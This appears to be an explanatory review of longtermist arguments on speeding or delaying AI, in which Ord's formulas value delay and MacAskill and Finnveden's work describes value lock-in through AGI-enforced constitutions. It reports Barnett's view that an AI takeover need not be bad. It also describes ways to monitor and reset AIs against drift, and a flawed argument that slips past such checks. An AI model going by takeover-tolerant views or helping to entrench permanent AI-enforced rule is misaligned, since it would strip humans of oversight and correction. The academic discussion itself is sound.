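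However, much of the harm that worries critics of haste would fall on beings other than the people alive today. A locked-in regime might give everyone now alive a long and comfortable life while mistreating digital minds or wasting most of what later generations could have achieved. Neither harm would lower q₁. Bostrom also sets aside the moral status of digital minds as one of several "arcane" matters. Because the model leaves out most of those who would suffer from flawed lock-in, it can't be used to decide whether that risk justifies delay.

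### Living people or the human species?

Barnett questions whether concern for the far future supports delay. According to Barnett, effective altruists usually start from Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed, and add that slowing AI would reduce the risk that AI destroys or takes control of humanity.

Barnett objects that an AI takeover is unlike an asteroid strike, which could end civilisation for good, because AI systems that replaced humans might build their own civilisation and spread through space. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally has no reason to prefer humans as such. Defenders of delay would therefore need evidence that AI systems would lack consciousness, cause great suffering or pursue worse goals than humans to show that a takeover would be a disaster in utilitarian terms. Barnett thinks they rarely provide it, and concludes that the usual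 case for delay depends on a preference for the human species.

Barnett argues that concern for people alive now can also favour speed. Barnett agrees that human extinction would be terrible for them, but they also stand to gain from AI that cures diseases and slows ageing, and many would die during a long delay. Barnett cites the economist Charles Jones, who modelled how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth and found that it should accept much more if AI also reduces mortality. Barnett considers acceleration the more sensible personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent, but accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thought extinction very likely.

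This criticism only partly applies to the lock-in case for slowing down. That case assumes only that some values would produce a much better future than others, whoever holds them, and not that humans matter more than AI systems. Its proponents still need the kind of evidence Barnett demands, to show that a slower transition would lead to the better values prevailing. And someone who gives most weight to living people could accept all its claims about the far future and still prefer to hurry.

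### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most common complaint about Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out much of what living people want. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out on LessWrong that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may also want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours speed, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He conceded that a wish for humanity to continue belongs in the analysis that the paper postponed.

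The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar point more angrily in *Full speed ahead!*. He suggests that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth accepting for the chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95 per cent or even 1 per cent, but would ask what the questioner had been smoking. In Bostrom's models, launching immediately at a risk of 95 per cent is sometimes optimal, but only under particular assumptions. In the basic timing model, this happens when waiting would barely improve safety. With a 3 per cent discount rate and no improvement in safety, it is optimal never to launch at that level of risk.

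Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population whether it wants superintelligence. Häggström thinks a solid majority of humanity should agree before anyone builds it, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. This objection would stand even if Bostrom's calculations were right, since a good expected outcome does not give a company the right to gamble with everyone's life. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said one can study the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice.

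Häggström sees the restriction to a person-affecting view as a "deniability clause". If readers object to the recommendation, Bostrom can say that it only follows from one moral view, while policymakers who like it may take it literally. Bostrom has said that he does not hold this view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible one, which is a fair reason to study it. But phrases such as "swift to harbor" are easier to remember than the restriction, and people could easily quote them as general advice.

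Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thinks the view is too weak to deserve such a central place. Habryka argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments usually do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the far future. Habryka agreed that governments care less about the future, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another commenter doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

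Bostrom compares ordinary life, a very long life and death. A commenter called cousin_it further objected that AI could also bring something worse than death, if the powerful used it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone replied that such rulers would have no economic need for servants once machines did everything better. Cousin_it answered that some people enjoy dominating others even when they gain nothing economically. If outcomes like this are at all likely, using an average quality of life hides the most important danger, and living for extra centuries would make it worse.

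One commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. The commenter used Bostrom's basic timing model but assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away, and expected remaining life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The launch came at least four years later in every case in Bostrom's table, and 10 to 20 years later in many. The 10 per cent is arbitrary, and waiting achieves nothing in the cases where safety never improves. But people who expect to live for a thousand years could give up a tenth of that and still far outlive anyone today.

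## How much a delay costs and how much better values are worth

On an impersonal view, a delay matters mainly for how much of the whole future it would lose and whether better values could make up for that loss. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Ord offers a way to measure the loss from delay and the gain from better values on the same scale.

### The future as an area under a curve

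Ord draws a graph with time on the horizontal axis and the value that humanity produces at each moment on the vertical one. What counts as value depends on one's moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve is all the happiness at that time minus all the suffering, but someone else could include knowledge, art or equality. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve from today until humanity's end:

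V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ.

Here v(t) is the height of the curve at time t, τ is the number of years the future lasts, and v̄ is the average height. The height today is v₀, and the height at the end is vτ.

An advancement moves the whole curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every stage δt years sooner. Suppose that something beyond human control, such as the death of the Sun, fixes the date of the end. To find the gain, divide the area under the original curve into A, the first δt years, and B, everything after that. Without the advancement, the future is worth A + B. With it, humanity skips A, goes straight to B and finishes B with δt years to spare. If those extra years are worth C, the future is now worth B + C, and the gain is C − A. As long as the curve changes little over so short a time, A is roughly a rectangle of height v₀ and width δt, and C is roughly one of height vτ and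 the same width. The gain is therefore about

(vτ − v₀) × δt.

A one-year advancement exchanges a year at today's level for a year at the final level, regardless of the shape of the curve in between and whether the future lasts a million years or a billion. A delay is an advancement with a negative δt, so it loses what an advancement of the same size would gain.

An enhancement makes the curve higher by the same proportion everywhere. If γ is the factor of increase (1.01 for a 1 per cent improvement), the future is worth γ × v̄ × τ, and the gain is

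(γ − 1) × v̄ × τ.

This formula still contains τ, so if the future lasts twice as long, an enhancement is worth twice as much, while an advancement is worth the same. Preventing an existential catastrophe has the same form as an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81 ÷ 80, or 1.0125, which is as good as making every moment of it 1.25 per cent better.

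People who favour speed might hope for more than an advancement. Ord also considers speed-ups, which make progress permanently faster, so that humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Their value can grow with the length of the future. But a breakthrough that someone else would soon have made is only an advancement. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world. In the forum discussion of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (Ord, 2023), MacAskill added that growth must eventually reach a plateau or a physical limit, after which an earlier period of faster growth has only brought things forward.

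### If progress also brings the end forward

These formulas assume that the end comes on the same date whatever people do. Ord drops that assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Suppose humanity will one day invent a technology that destroys it soon afterwards. Advancing all progress by δt years would bring that invention forward too. Humanity would still skip A but would never get C. The future would be worth B instead of A + B, a change of −A, or about

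−v₀ × δt.

The essay compares speeding up the transition to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. A delay would postpone the better future but add time at today's level, which is a benefit as long as present life has positive value overall.

Ord's essay does not conclude that progress is bad. Faster progress would not change when an asteroid hit or the Sun died, but it might bring nuclear war, exhausted resources or an accumulation of bureaucracy sooner. Nobody knows which kind of end humanity will face. Economists rarely address the question because many of their models either have no end date or give little weight to the distant future. Faster progress might also get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, as in the "time of perils" argument for speed. An advancement that skips a year of danger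 along with a year of ordinary life can be worthwhile even if progress brings humanity's end closer.

### A ten-year delay and a 1 per cent improvement

The following example applies Ord's formulas but is not his own. It keeps the fixed end date, the assumption more favourable to speed, and treats a delay in AI as a delay in everything. In the forum discussion, Ord found it plausible that advancing AI would advance roughly everything else, but still thought reducing existential risk by 0.0001 per cent would be easier than bringing AI forward by a year.

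Suppose that advanced AI would quickly raise humanity to a plateau, where it would stay for a billion years, and that the value of the present is negligible by comparison. These assumptions maximize the estimated loss from delay, because they give the years spent waiting no value. A ten-year delay loses ten of the billion years, or one part in 100 million.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the transition locks in humanity's values. If it does, ten more years of preparation would improve those values enough to raise the value of every later moment by 1 per cent. If it doesn't, the preparation would make no lasting difference. The expected gain is 0.2 × 1 per cent, or 0.2 per cent of the future's value, which is 200,000 times the loss from the delay.

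| Length of the future | Share lost to the delay | Expected gain from better values | Gain ÷ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 0.000001% | 0.2% | 200,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 0.2% | 200 |
| 5,000 years | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 |

On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if the future lasts more than 5,000 years, about as long as people have been writing.

The ratio would change if value followed a different curve over time. Ord suggests that value might grow with the cube of time as humanity spread through space. The last years would then be better than average, so a ten-year delay would lose four parts in 100 million instead of one. A delay would lose far more if growth stayed exponential until the very end, because it would make every later moment worse by the same proportion, like an enhancement in reverse. At 2 per cent growth a year, waiting ten years would lose about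 18 per cent of all future value. In the *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters* (2025), Ord accepts that advancements could compete with reducing existential risk in such a future, but considers this kind of growth unlikely over the very long run.

A delay in Ord's strict sense, where everything happens ten years later, including moral progress, would not produce the 0.2 per cent gain, because people would reach lock-in with the same values they would have had anyway. The gain depends on values and institutions continuing to improve while AI is delayed, and it is an open question whether they would. In his essay, Ord calls moving some kinds of progress ahead of others "differential progress", and suggests that it might mean promoting moral and institutional progress while perhaps even delaying science and technology.

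A delay might also make values worse. If a ten-year delay led to the lock-in of values that made every later moment 1 per cent worse, the expected loss would be 0.2 per cent, again 200,000 times the loss from the delay itself. A very long future therefore raises the stakes but doesn't settle whether to delay. If a delay were certain to make the locked-in values either 1 per cent better or 1 per cent worse, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of improvement was above 50.00025 per cent. Nobody can estimate the effects of a political slowdown that precisely. On the impersonal view, whether values would improve or worsen matters much more than the ten years.

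### Extinction risk during the delay

Waiting could also leave humanity exposed to danger for longer. For the same reason that *Astronomical Waste* ranked safety above speed, a small extra risk can outweigh a modest improvement in values. MacAskill and Assadi provide a formula for such cases in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let P₀ be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe if someone does nothing useful, and K₀ the expected value of the future if it does. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities after some action. If the value of the future after a catastrophe is close to zero, the action changes expected value by

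(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

For simplicity, suppose P₀ and K₀ are both 1, and the ten-year delay adds 0.1 per cent to the risk of extinction each year. The total added risk is about 1 per cent, so P₁ is 0.99. The expected improvement in values makes K₁ 1.002. The existential impact is −0.01 and the trajectory impact is about +0.002, so the delay does five times as much harm as good. It would break even at an extra risk of about 0.02 per cent a year, or one in 5,000.

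This calculation should count only the danger that the delay itself adds. Postponing the transition to advanced AI adds no risk of nuclear war if the yearly risk would be just as high afterward, but if a well-designed superintelligence would end that risk, each year of delay adds another year of it. The calculation also leaves out any reduction in the risk of extinction by AI, because the lock-in argument for slowing down sets that risk aside, though anyone making a real decision would have to include it.

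Under the formula, values can also matter more than survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists could soon have biological weapons capable of killing everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. This government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural diversity would make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. The existential impact is +1 per cent and the trajectory impact is −5 per cent, so governments that cared only about survival would wrongly choose to form it.

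Some lock-ins, like extinction, are existential catastrophes, so a slowdown that prevented one would have existential impact. A milder flawed lock-in would affect only the trajectory term. Counting only a slowdown's trajectory impact could therefore miss the worst lock-ins the slowdown might prevent.

### Galaxies out of reach

The ten-year example assumes that humanity could settle the same amount of space whenever it started, but waiting reduces the total, as Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, light sent from Earth today could never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. The limit moves inwards by about a light year each year, and on average three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach.

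Each second of delay puts thousands of stars out of reach, but the yearly loss is only about one part in 5 billion of everything within reach. Humanity could wait a million years and lose only 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, or 50 million years and lose 1 per cent. These proportions would hardly change if spacecraft could travel at only a few per cent of the speed of light. Ord concludes that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

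If we grant that each year of delay in AI would delay expansion into space by a year, a ten-year delay would lose us two parts in a billion of the reachable galaxies. That adds about a fifth to the loss in the billion-year example. Unlike the ten lost years, the lost galaxies would reduce what a civilisation could do at every later moment. In Ord's terms, this is a tiny diminution. The loss stays the same share of the total however long the future lasts, so a 0.2 per cent gain can never be more than about a million times the loss from the delay.

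The assumption probably overstates the loss from delay. If countries agreed to a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, expansion would have to wait anyway, and slowing AI over the same years might lose no galaxies. The starlight that Bostrom counted as wasted may also matter less than it seems. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. Ord reasons that if a civilisation could harness a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, the starlight lost before the civilisation arrived would be insignificant.

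All of this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion keeps a constant density. If its density grew instead, the universe might tear itself apart at a definite date, and we could lose far more by waiting. If its density fell fast enough, there would be no fixed limit on the number of galaxies we could reach. Measurements fit the standard model, but Ord notes that they cannot yet rule out the alternatives.

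### How much room there is to improve

Whether 1 per cent is a modest or an ambitious improvement depends on how good the future would otherwise be. MacAskill's illustrative figures, 80 per cent for Surviving and 10 per cent for Flourishing, leave plenty of room for improvement. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 10.1 per cent would be a 1 per cent improvement in Ord's sense. If a surviving civilisation could already expect to achieve 95 per cent of the best feasible future, even perfect values would improve its future by only about 5 per cent.

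Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a technical companion by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, tests how much the comparison depends on these estimates. The third column below shows the gain from making every surviving future as good as possible, divided by the gain from making survival certain. The last column compares the gain from adding one percentage point to Flourishing with the gain from adding one to Surviving.

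| Surviving | Flourishing | Closing the whole gap | One percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

More is at stake in flourishing in every row, but how much more depends greatly on the estimates and the measure used. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the first measure and, allowing for their uncertainty, put the ratio at around 100. Estimating both quantities at 65 per cent would give a ratio of 1.

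The *Supplement* also argues that saving a world from catastrophe may be worth less than it appears, because a world that needs saving is probably in bad shape. If the world is equally likely to be well run (Flourishing of 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe) or badly run (Flourishing of 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk), average Flourishing is 10 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, the world has a 95 per cent chance of being badly run, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9 per cent. If the extra extinction risk from a delay were concentrated in badly run worlds to the same degree, the expected loss from the delay in the earlier example would shrink from about 1 per cent of the future to about 0.2 per cent, roughly the same as the gain. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge an argument in the opposite direction and say the matter is debatable.

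They are more doubtful that people can deliberately improve Flourishing. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules about AI rights or space often require international agreement. People also have strong personal reasons to avoid dying. The US government values a life at about $10 million, and at that value Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them by 0.1 percentage points. There is no comparable demand for using other solar systems well.

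Forethought's companion piece lists lack of time among the strongest objections to work on values. AI safety took many years to develop as a field, and superintelligence might arrive before work on values could have much effect. The work looks more promising if AGI is at least three years away. Slowing AI down could weaken the objection by adding some of the time needed, as long as people used it to work on values.

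### What the comparison takes for granted

Ord weighs value in the distant future the same as value today. Economists usually discount future money, partly because later generations will probably be richer and gain less from each dollar, but this is no reason to discount their happiness. Some economists also discount happiness itself, on the grounds that people are impatient. Ord rejects this and cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when benefits arrive if those benefits go to others.

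A small discount rate would reverse the result. If each year counted for 1 per cent less than the one before, a ten-year delay would lose almost 10 per cent of the value of an endless plateau, nearly 50 times the gain from better values. The two would be equal at a rate of about 0.02 per cent a year.

A permanent risk of extinction would have much the same effect as a discount rate. If humanity faced a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year for ever, it would last only 1,000 years on average. A billion-year future is realistic only if the annual risk eventually falls almost to zero. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that the future lasts a billion years, and that it otherwise lasts a thousand. The expected length is then about ten million years, and the expected gain in the example is still 2,000 times the expected loss. Nearly all of that gain comes from the unlikely long future,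 so a reader who distrusts arguments that rely on small probabilities of huge benefits has reason to distrust this one.

Ord's method also requires value to add up over time. This rules out judging the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, or holding that further good lives matter less as the total grows. If total value has an upper limit, a long and fairly good future might already be close to it. Making that future 1 per cent better or ten years longer would then add very little, and avoiding extinction would be far more important than either.

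MacAskill and Assadi see the appeal of a limit on total value. In *Beyond Existential Risk* they imagine a society of a hundred billion happy and free people, and find it hard to believe that any better future could justify a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. But they also point out that such a limit makes the right choice today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, which seems absurd. Badness doesn't seem to have a limit either, since ten times as many beings in agony is plausibly ten times as bad. Preventing the lock-in of cruel values could therefore be extremely important even if improving an already good world were not.

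The most demanding assumption is that the improvement would not have come anyway. Ord calls this a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements. Suppose a ten-year delay made life on the plateau 1 per cent better, but the same improvement would have come a century later without the delay. The benefit would be 1 per cent of a hundred years, or one year on the plateau, compared with the ten years lost. The improvement would have to last 1,000 years to make up for the delay, or 5,000 years if it had only a one in five chance of lasting. Preventing extinction easily meets Ord's condition, because nobody can reverse extinction later.

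MacAskill replied in the forum discussion that later generations may not make an improvement because they may not want it. If one society were run by people who care only about pleasure and another by people who care only about satisfying preferences, the second would have no reason of its own to change, even if the first produced more value. Ord agreed that lock-in is a good answer to the challenge, but would call permanent rule by a mistaken moral theory an existential catastrophe. He suggested that clearer examples of an enhancement might involve smaller or partial lock-ins. Whichever label is right, the improvement is permanent only if something prevents later generations from catching up. If nothing can, the loss from the ten-year delay may well outweigh the gain from better values.

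## Whether values can be locked in for cosmic time, and how soon

No government in history has come close to lasting a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* gives four main reasons states have been unstable. Foreign powers conquer them, as the Allies conquered Nazi Germany 12 years into what was meant to be a thousand-year Reich. Leaders grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. New technologies favour new values, as when printing helped Protestantism spread. And soldiers, officials or ordinary citizens sometimes overthrow their rulers.

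Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to overcome all four. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim only that extreme stability would be feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would choose it.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how this might work. MacAskill imagines a hegemon, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government with more military power than everyone else. It wants its constitution to last for ever, and takes four steps:

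1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police robots might obey the constitution, ask the AGI when the text is unclear, and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many different places.
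4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time, to check that the AGIs doing the daily work still have the same goals after years of learning.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

The method could also work without a hegemon. A country could use it at home, which would affect the far future if that country kept a share of world power. Two rivals could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty.

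### Storing values for a billion years

Writing already lets people influence the world long after they die, but it records only a little of what they thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that people could one day store whole minds, either as brain emulations or as AGIs that had discussed many difficult cases with an institution's founders. Such a mind could apply the founders' values to new situations, whether the founders wanted to preserve democracy, ban certain weapons or honour a particular religion.

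The stored data would also have to survive physical damage. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden estimated how much extra storage this would take. Suppose that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any given day, a rate typical of ordinary computer memory. A single bit then has only a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years without an error. But a computer could keep five copies of every bit and reset all five to the majority value once a day. An error would then become permanent only if three copies flipped on the same day, which has a probability of about

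10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³².

A billion years has 3.65 × 10¹¹ days and a petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the expected number of permanent errors is

3.4 × 10⁻³² × 3.65 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.0001.

The whole petabyte would therefore have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact. Keeping five such stores in different places would protect it against earthquakes and similar accidents, and would take 25 times the original space in total. The calculation assumes that someone keeps replacing worn-out hardware.

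A commenter asked whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for backups would fall behind its rivals. Finnveden replied that a civilisation would need this level of protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

### Keeping successors loyal

An institution would first need AGI that shared its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is easier than the alignment problem that AI companies face. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban less safe competitors. They expect that if nobody solves even this easier problem, misaligned AI will end up in control, which would also leave little of the future open.

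Copying an AGI perfectly doesn't guarantee that the copies will stay loyal, because a working AGI has to learn. If its goals were stored in a separate file, learning might leave them unchanged. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's might be too, in which case new experiences could change its values.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several safeguards for an institution that relies on AI. If an AI engineer spent years designing a new reactor, copies of the same AI that had spent much less time on the problem could review each design, and the institution could regularly test the engineer in simulated emergencies. Before a major decision, the institution could give several fresh copies of the original AI the relevant facts in different orders and see whether they agreed. If they didn't, it could choose a safe option and keep the argument that caused the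 disagreement away from its other systems. A very cautious institution could ban philosophy altogether or stop all technological progress.

These methods could be cruel, since a mind that is repeatedly tested and reset might be able to suffer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention this problem but leave it aside, partly because unscrupulous rulers might not care. They also admit they can't rule out every source of drift, and they are less sure about preventing it than about storing information or suppressing rebellion.

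Wei Dai, a commenter in the forum discussion, described a case that the safeguards might miss. A civilisation has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong and the design produces something else, but the AI is convinced because of a flaw in how all the civilisation's AIs reason. Fresh copies would share the flaw, so a majority vote wouldn't help. Finnveden answered that an "unreasonably conservative" civilisation could restrict most AIs to narrow jobs and allow none to do anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this a bad idea.

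Dai also questioned whether it is useful to call lock-in feasible without saying how much value would be lost. If the only reliable method sacrificed 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, few people with ambitious goals would want it. That makes deliberate lock-in less likely, unless the rulers care mainly about staying in power. A regime that banned philosophy and gave up most of what it could achieve would be a clear case of flawed lock-in.

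### Staying in power

Natural disasters would pose little threat to an AI civilisation with copies of everything it needed. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power.

Rebels would do no better if loyal AI ran the army, the police and the power stations. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expected the price to fall a long way. A rich government could then assign an AI to watch each person. The three researchers doubted that the government would need to, because it could probably stay in control by preventing people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

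They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by staying as it is. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens intervene.

All of this assumes that the institution is already dominant. In *AGI and Lock-in*, it becomes dominant because most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects that the danger therefore depends on something close to world peace, which looks unlikely in a century of rising climate stress. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser 2022) calls a decision about the long-term future that relies on this prospect "an expression of a lovely faith". But agreement is only one route to dominance. MacAskill thinks that an intelligence explosion would probably leave one country or alliance far ahead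 of the rest, even if they had been close at the start. If that is wrong and several powers remain evenly matched, global lock-in would need a treaty or some other mechanism.

### Rulers, successors and rivals

Values could also last without any formal constitution, for example if rulers stopped dying. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer lives alone might make less difference, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, so immortality would matter most in combination with loyal AI.

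If most future beings are digital, as MacAskill expects, their makers could also choose their values. A dictator wouldn't have to spy on citizens who were designed to approve of the regime. Free societies could also lock in their values without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and a new generation takes their place. If morality advances in the same way, a society that gave all new minds its current moral views might make no further moral progress.

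People with precise control over their own minds might make their beliefs permanent. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Social pressure might lead many others to do the same. This would be most dangerous if people who had done this held power for a very long time.

Civilisation would eventually discover every important technology, a state known as technological maturity. After that, no group could overtake its rulers by inventing something new.

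The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign competitors to compare itself with, and a dictator could avoid hearing opposing arguments altogether. MacAskill notes that a dictator might still choose to reflect or give up power, but considers this less likely than in an open society.

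### Settling the stars

Space settlement could lead to lock-in even if nobody ruled the world. Almost all usable resources lie outside the solar system, and the first owners of easily defended star systems could keep those systems, whether they got them by racing, by auction or under a treaty. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, but MacAskill thinks defenders in space could have a permanent advantage.

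Space settlement could begin quickly once the technology existed. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe a project that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines mine the planet and turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors beam energy back to power more mining, so the project grows exponentially. If each batch of collectors takes five years to make and put in place, the machines use up the planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

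The collectors then power the launch of probes to every bright galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself on arrival. The launch times below assume that the collectors use a third of the Sun's output, that half the launch energy is lost, and that some probes will hit dust on the way.

| How the probe slows down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Bright galaxies within reach | Time needed to power the launch |
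|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket, slowed by cosmic expansion | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

These times depend heavily on the size of the machine. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a 1980 design, the launch would take between about 750 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg are least sure about rocket efficiency and dust. If intergalactic space contained ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) also assumes that such probes are feasible and need little energy, but warns that a change in cosmology could dramatically alter this assessment.

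The mining project would take thirty-one years from whenever it starts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that people will develop the necessary AI and self-copying machines within the next few thousand years. MacAskill's much earlier date depends on an intelligence explosion. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader thought the first swarm of solar collectors might be only 10 to 35 years away and could give its builder a decisive advantage. Another guessed that growth on Earth would settle the contest before anyone went to space. A more sceptical reader argued that radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets make permanent dominance by one group less likely.

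If settlement began, direct travel might help preserve the founders' values. In earlier models, settlers moved from star to star in short hops, so each generation of colonies could drift further from the original values. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, probes fly straight to their destinations, and in the extreme case no colony is more than two steps from home. Rulers would also have a reason to launch early. Because the universe is expanding, dissidents with a head start could escape forever, unless the government had already sent what Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes" to the places they might go.

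### Lock-in escape velocity

The point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to find a way to stay for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the government has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each period, and that the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. It needs 17 periods to pass a million years, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent. If the risk also halves each period, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. But if every period lasts ten years and the risk stays at 5 per cent, the government has less than a 1 per cent chance of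 lasting 1,000 years.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar process in which rulers also put off deciding what to lock in. They might first make society stable in a general way, then reflect for hundreds of years and gradually become less likely to change their minds, so lock-in would have no specific date.

The United States Constitution is a more hopeful example. If the United States built superintelligence first, and AGI then enforced institutions based on the Constitution's liberal values, the founders would have helped shape the far future without knowing that AI was possible.

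MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value. Variance measures uncertainty as the average squared distance from the expected value. For example, suppose the future's expected value is 50 points, events this century will raise or lower it by 10, and later events will raise or lower it by another 14. If both directions are equally likely each time, the total variance is 10² + 14² = 296, and this century accounts for 100 of it, or about a third.

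MacAskill attributes most of that third of the variance to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. His estimate is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and it leaves the other two-thirds to later centuries. It also describes how much events will settle, which may be far more than anyone can deliberately influence.

MacAskill cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated probability of AGI in August 2025 was 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. Lock-in might not follow immediately, because developers might take longer to make AGI stable enough for it.

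### Why the past may be a poor guide

History has been in constant flux, so sceptics can ask why this should ever end. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball bounces unpredictably but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that a period of flux can end, but gives no reason to think this one will. Better evidence is that rulers fell for particular reasons, such as death and rebellion, which AGI could remove. The strength of this evidence depends on whether those reasons account for most of the instability.

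People who argue that the effects of present actions fade over time usually make an exception for extinction. MacAskill replies that even extinction might not leave our part of space empty. He thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another intelligent species would eventually build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would settle the region if no civilisation from Earth did at about 50 per cent. If both chances are one half, there is only a 25 per cent chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears.

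People who reject that discount must believe that a human civilisation would be better than whatever would replace it, so they can't refuse to compare other distant futures. But a sceptic could consistently accept the discount and still doubt that any other effect lasts.

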